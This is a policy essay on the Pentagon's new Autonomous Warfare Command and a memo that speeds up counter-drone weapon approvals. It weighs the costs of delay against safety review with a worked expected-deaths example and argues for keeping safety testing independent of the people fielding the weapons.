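Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two days earlier he had signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. The memo gives the best available picture of how the Pentagon wants to balance risk and delay.

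ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo under which commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials should issue interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the official announcement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The memo does not authorise anyone to compromise safety.

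Much of this is reasonable. Two of the four barriers it targets are permission to connect to networks and access to radio frequencies, and speeding those up does not weaken a safety board. A second review of an identical weapon in an identical place also adds little, but it is hard to decide what counts as identical. A gun approved for a desert base may be unchanged when it moves to a depot, but its stray bullets could land on a road there.

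Delay can certainly cost lives. Suppose drones kill four guards a year across 50 depots, and a new weapon would save three of them. A further three-month safety review would then cost 0.75 expected lives. Suppose also that a serious fault, if the weapon had one, would kill six people before engineers corrected it. The review saves more lives than it costs only if its chance of finding such a fault is above 12.5%:

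| Chance that the review finds the fault | Expected deaths prevented by the review | Expected deaths caused by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.75 |

People who favour speed tend to assume a low chance of a hidden fault, and those who favour review a high one. Without published results from past reviews, neither side can show it is right. An interim approval can be a good compromise. If the weapon went to ten depots during the review, they would get protection at once, and a hidden fault would endanger far fewer people than it would under full deployment. The comparison also leaves out who would die. Guards would gain most of the protection, but a fault might also kill passers-by who had not agreed to the risk.

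The Department of Defense describes senior approvals as supplementary to other requirements, so on paper they do not replace safety review. They could even give safety specialists more influence, if an under secretary listened to an engineer whom the programme had ignored. But senior officials depend on evidence that others have collected, so their approval can't make up for work that nobody has done. They also have their own reasons to want the weapon. They must check that its use of AI follows the Department's responsible AI strategy, but KJZZ reported that four of the ten project officials surveyed by congressional auditors said their requirements weren't aligned with the Department's responsible AI tenets. Some of those projects were at an early stage.

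The greater threat to independence is giving the people responsible for fielding weapons quickly a role in checking them. Under the counter-drone memo, a task force set up to defeat drones coordinates weapons safety reviews with the Pentagon's manager for unmanned systems. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, that manager's office is also designing an acquisition process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The Senate committee's bill would create a robotics command with its own operational test authority. The command would know its machines well and could test them quickly, but it would also depend on the success of the weapons it was judging.

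These arrangements are not yet settled. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that officials planned to discuss its acquisition powers with Congress by the end of 2026. Congress could let the command buy and field weapons quickly while leaving the safety board and the final operational test to people outside it. Anyone who found that the depot robot's next software update failed at dusk would then not work for the person waiting to deploy it.
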